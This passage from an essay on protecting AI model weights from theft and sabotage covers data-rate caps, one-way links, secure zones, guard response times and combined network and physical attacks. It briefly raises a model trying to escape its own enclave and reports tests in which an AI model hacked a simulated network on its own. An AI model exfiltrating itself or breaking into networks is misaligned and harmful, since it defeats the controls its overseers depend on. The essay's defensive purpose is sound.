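The alternative, destroying the storage devices, takes far longer. A worker wrecking one drive a minute would need nearly 17 hours for 1,000 drives.

### The EP-3 aircraft in 2001

On 1 April 2001, the crew of a US Navy EP-3E surveillance aircraft had to attempt this kind of destruction after a Chinese fighter collided with their plane near Hainan Island. They landed at a Chinese airfield 29 minutes later and left the aircraft about 26 minutes after landing. In between, they tried to destroy the secret equipment and documents on board.

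The U.S. Navy and NSA's *EP-3 Damage Assessment* concluded that the crew had enough time to throw all the sensitive material out of the aircraft, but not enough to destroy it with the tools and training they had. An earlier Navy report, quoted by CBS News, had emphasized that the crew had "very little time prior to landing".

The aircraft had no shredder, and its fire axe was a dull hatchet about 40 cm long. Only one of the 24 people on board had taken part in an in-flight destruction drill. One officer expected the aircraft to come down in the sea, so he decided against throwing secret material out. For the same reason, somebody stowed a laptop in the galley without damaging it.

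The crew threw another computer to the floor, but when investigators repeated this in a laboratory, the hard drive survived. China later returned both computers with shattered drives. The investigators believed the Chinese had copied the data and then broken the drives.

The captured encryption equipment did much less harm. Its designers assumed the United States would sometimes lose such devices, so the secrecy of its messages depended on keys that operators normally changed every day. Within 15 hours of the landing, the United States had replaced every key except one used worldwide for GPS. Replacing that one took nearly two weeks because it had 250,000 users, according to The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017). The assessment rated the damage from lost encryption material as low and the damage to tactical intelligence gathering as medium.

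The investigators recommended designing other secret systems the same way, for instance by encrypting laptops so that a captured one would be useless. An owner of weights can do the same, but has to erase the key before a thief gets it. Replacing a stolen key protects future radio messages, but it doesn't stop a thief from using the old key to open a stolen copy of the weights.

The owner also has to know where every copy of the key and the weights is. The inventory that the EP-3 crew left on the ground was so incomplete that investigators discovered some of the secret material only when they got the aircraft back. An AI company would have the same problem if it erased a key at one site but forgot a second copy on an engineer's machine.

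### Slowing the way out

Thiergart and colleagues focus most on limiting how fast data can leave. They would put machines with access to the weights in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated part of the company's network inside a single building. Hardware at its boundary would cap the outgoing data rate, so that stealing a whole model would take impractically long even if nobody noticed the attempt. The draft doesn't set an exact limit, because the right one depends on the size of the model and the attackers the company expects.

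The cap slows theft while still allowing normal use because weights are much larger than a model's answers. If a token takes up 4 bytes, a 1-megabit connection can carry about 31,000 tokens a second, enough to serve about 300 people at 100 tokens a second each. Sending out a terabyte of weights over the same connection would take 93 days.

But a popular service needs a faster connection. A site serving a million people at once would have to send 3.2 gigabits a second, and at that speed thieves could send out a terabyte in 42 minutes. The company could reduce the traffic by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending its answers, as the draft suggests, or spread its customers over many enclaves. More enclaves would mean more copies to guard, though, and thieves who got into several might take a different part of the model from each. In the talk *Security* (2025), Thiergart,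 who co-leads the group behind the standard, still treated it as an open question whether companies could keep serving customers at this level of security.

A slow transfer also gives the owner more chances to notice it. If each daily check had an independent 5% chance of spotting the theft, the owner would have a 99% chance of catching a theft that took 93 days, but at most a 5% chance of catching one that took 22 hours. But the checks may not be independent, because whatever hides the theft on one day could hide it on the next. IAPS reports that Chinese state-sponsored groups have stayed undetected in important US networks for months or even years. Against them, 93 days may be too short, and a company might want a cap ten times lower, which would stretch the theft to two and a half years.

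Thieves might also shrink the model before sending it. If they could store each weight in a quarter of the space and still have a useful model, sending it would take 23 days instead of 93. So the owner should base the cap on the smallest copy worth stealing.

Some secrets are too small for a bandwidth cap to protect. Thiergart said in the 2025 talk that an important idea for building a model may take only a couple of lines of code. A 10-kilobyte file would cross a 1-megabit-per-second connection in less than a tenth of a second.

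The cap also doesn't stop people from carrying drives out. Under the draft, a company that needs to move more data than the cap allows has to send it on encrypted drives, so it would have shipments to protect. More than half of the thefts in the IAEA's records took place during authorized transport, which is a reason to send the decryption key separately.

### One-way links

A data diode is a device that physically limits data to travelling in one direction. If the connection into a site is one-way, staff can send in questions and software, but nobody can use that connection to take weights out. Like the speed cap, a diode works even when nobody is monitoring it.

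However, a site that answers questions also has to send the answers out, and an outgoing one-way link could carry weights just as easily, so the link still needs a speed cap or a strict check on what passes through. A diode is most useful where nothing has to come back out, such as a store of backup copies. Even there, the owner would need a slower, more closely supervised way to retrieve a backup.

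One-way links are central to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), a design for sites that run finished models and don't train new ones. It also divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses mathematical proofs to check the most important components. RAND says such sites could be built today with proven technology, while Thiergart and colleagues are aiming for 2028 or 2029. The timelines probably differ because the sites have to do different work. RAND's sites would have fixed software, limited connections and little physical access, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect companies that are still training models and running experiments, and that work is much harder to do with fixed software.

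### Buildings, doors and guards

The draft standard requires secure areas, called Red Zones, to have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, and no windows unless a safety code requires them. Shielding keeps radio signals in, because attackers may be able to learn secrets from the equipment's electromagnetic emissions. Staff can't bring in wireless devices.

At least two authorized people must be present at all times, and they must escort anyone without the highest clearance. Every entrance and exit has a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that stops one person from following another through. A mantrap can also hold someone while guards check them, so it can contain people as well as keep them out.

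The draft is much less specific about guards. It sets the 5- and 15-minute deadlines but doesn't say how many responders a site needs or what weapons and training they must have. A company could meet the deadlines with two unarmed officers, who would be no use against an armed team. This first version mainly covers things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so later versions may add requirements for guards. They should, because recruiting and training an armed force also takes time.

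Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether a company's own chief security officer could certify that a site meets the requirements. That arrangement would resemble the problem at Y-12, where federal assessors had relied heavily on the contractors' self-assessments.

IAPS recommends that governments develop a security standard for AI data centres in stages, pay for research on preventing theft, arrange for companies to share reports of breaches and near misses, and move the supply of key components out of China. NIST, the US standards agency, has since published a draft on AI data centre security. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the draft calls for encryption, strict access control and "sometimes physical air-gapping", meaning no connection to outside networks.

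### Do weights call for denial of access?

The argument for denial of access is that a theft of weights can't be undone. RAND warned in 2024 that a thief would gain a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse" a stolen model. If one copy is enough to abuse the model and the guards might be slow, the safest plan is to keep everyone away from the machines.

Planners at nuclear sites choose denial of access when attackers could do the harm as soon as they reached the material. Attackers who reached readable weights on a fast connection could do it almost that quickly. If the weights were encrypted and the connection was capped at 1 megabit per second, attackers could hold the storage room for an hour and send out less than half a gigabyte. They might still carry out drives, but the data on them would be encrypted. A site with both measures could accept a break-in at its storage servers as long as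 the keys were safe.

Denial of access is still the right aim wherever an intruder could compromise the weights in a short visit. Such places include running machines that hold readable weights, the equipment that stores keys, and any workstation that can order a large transfer. A site might put its closest guards and strongest doors around these and protect the rest of the building less heavily.

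The boundary is also harder to draw than at a vault. Thiergart said in 2025 that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops. Guards who keep every intruder out of the data centre haven't denied access to a model if there is a copy on a laptop elsewhere. Moving all the copies behind one boundary would probably improve denial more than adding guards would, much as DOE could defend one full vault more cheaply than several half-empty ones.

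### Can engineering replace the guards?

Engineering matters more than guards in preventing theft over a network. A speed cap works at all hours and doesn't depend on a guard judging an alarm to be real. It can also stop thieves whom guards never see, including employees authorized to be in the room. It would apply even if the model itself were trying to escape. Thiergart and colleagues treat that risk as a form of insider threat, although their draft has no measures specifically for it.

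It is less convincing against people inside the building. A skilled team with enough time alone with a machine may defeat protections that would have held for half an hour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts would need 40 minutes to get readable weights out of a protected chip. Guards who arrived in 15 minutes would stop them, but guards who took 60 would be 20 minutes late. Guards still have to arrive before the chip's protection fails, just as they have to reach a vault before attackers break through the concrete.

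Much of this engineering is also not yet in place. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading AI companies were between levels 2 and 3 on the five-level scale, and that a few might be starting on level 4. That informal estimate is now a year and a half old, but the 2026 draft still describes gaps in the chips that companies can buy. Until better chips are available, a company with readable weights on exposed machines needs guards close enough to make up for the missing protection.

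### Is a remote or inside thief more likely than an armed raid?

Three known cases support this view, since none involved a forced break-in. An employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a Mistral model, and LLaMA leaked within about a week of Meta offering it to outside researchers. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart also cited a Google engineer who took more than 500 confidential documents about chip design.

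*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute on 1 December 2026, provides new evidence on remote attacks. In its tests, two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every completed run, although the designers had not planted a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

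At that speed, a thief who then found readable weights on a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could finish the whole theft in about five and a half hours. If outbound traffic were capped at 1 megabit per second, the theft would take three months, and the break-in would be a tiny part of it. So as break-ins get faster and cheaper, more of the delay has to come from limiting how fast data can leave the site.

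The conditions favoured the attacker. OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The target was a company network, which is much easier to steal from than an isolated enclave with a speed cap. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the slightly older GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges on real software and hardware but none of the "Elite" ones.

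Safeguards on public models may soon offer little reassurance. The AI Security Institute found earlier in the year that freely available models, which were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones in cyber skills in 2025, were catching up. It cautioned that they might not match the most recent jumps. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to reassess their resilience now.

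The evidence justifies ranking remote and insider theft as the top threats to an AI company. It is a poor guide to how rare armed raids will be in future, because thieves choose the easiest route. If companies block theft over the network and limit what employees can do alone, a state that badly wants a model may find a physical operation more attractive. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes the leading training sites as an unprecedented concentration of value, and capable states as likely attackers. A company that secures its network should therefore expect to need better guards afterwards.

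### Putting networks and guards in one model

Attackers can also combine the two routes, for example by disabling an alarm over the network before entering the building. If a separate team analyzes each route, both teams could miss this.

Suppose the door sensors at an invented site have a 0.95 chance of detecting an intruder. Attackers first get into the company's network, which the owner has a 0.3 chance of noticing, and then switch off the sensors, which the owner has a 0.5 chance of noticing. If both go unnoticed, a passing guard still has a 0.2 chance of seeing the intruder. The chance of detecting the attack is:

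1 − (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.72

The guards' own analysis would have given 0.95. If the owner treated a silent sensor as an alarm, and so had a 0.9 chance of noticing the switch-off, the figure would rise to 0.94. This change is cheap, but it works only if somebody investigates when a sensor goes silent.

Combining the two timelines is harder than combining the probabilities. Guards measure their response in minutes, while attackers may spend months in a network before anyone approaches the building. A network alarm could give the guards weeks of warning, but only if the people who see it tell them. The draft standard requires the insider threat programme to coordinate computer security, physical security, personnel, legal and human resources staff, which should help warnings reach the guards.

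The attack may also have no fixed order. Thieves could copy the encrypted files in March and steal the key in June, or steal the key first. EASI models a path as a single sequence of tasks, so it can't represent this well. A better model would list the combinations of things the thieves need, as the NRC does with target sets, and work out a separate timeline for each.

Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, tried a different method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), on an AI data centre facing a hostile state. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent and work back to the decisions and controls that could let them happen. The method treats people, software and doors in the same way, so it is well suited to finding attacks that combine them. Comer and Young found that it helped settle arguments about security, but that analysts needed subject experts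 to get the details right and a facilitator if they departed far from the standard process. STPA doesn't calculate whether guards will arrive in time, so a site would still need a timeline for the attacks it finds.

### Where containment and recapture still fit

Guards can contain and recapture anything at the site that can't leave over a network, such as AI chips. If someone steals chips, guards can close the exits and pursue the thieves, as they would for uranium. If the chips have erased their keys, the police are looking only for stolen hardware, not a copy of the model.

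Sabotage needs a different response. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. The attacks cut power and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage. Speed caps and encryption don't prevent this kind of damage, and guards at the gate can do little to stop a drone. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) argues that data centres are becoming more valuable targets for physical attack as public agencies come to depend on them.

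As at a reactor, guards aim to stop saboteurs who come on foot before they finish, and recapturing the site then lets staff in to make repairs. Backups at another site limit the harm. They matter more for weights than for machines, because a company can buy new machines but might need months to retrain the model. Each backup is another copy to guard, but it adds fairly little risk if it is well encrypted and its key is kept elsewhere.

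Some intruders may want to leave something behind, such as an altered component that would leak data later. Catching them on the way out doesn't remove it. The site would have to inspect every machine they could have reached, and if each inspection took two hours, a hall with 500 machines would need 1,000 hours of work. Locked doors between groups of racks would reduce this work by limiting how many machines the intruders could reach.

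Attackers might also seize a site while the model is running. A similar seizure at a plutonium vault would be close to the worst case, because the attackers might be able to use the material where it is. Unlike the vault's guards, a data centre's owner can make what the attackers came for useless remotely. If staff elsewhere cut the connection, erase the keys and switch off the power before the attackers have a readable copy, the weights in memory disappear too, leaving the attackers with machines and encrypted files they can't read. The commander can then surround the building and let negotiators take as long as they need.

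For this to work, the controls for the connection, the keys and the power have to be outside the building, and somebody on every shift needs the authority to use them at once. One of the EP-3's officers learned that the pilot meant to land but didn't tell the others, who kept preparing for the aircraft to come down in the sea. Staff at an AI company would have to shut down a very expensive system on the basis of an alarm, so they need to have practised it.
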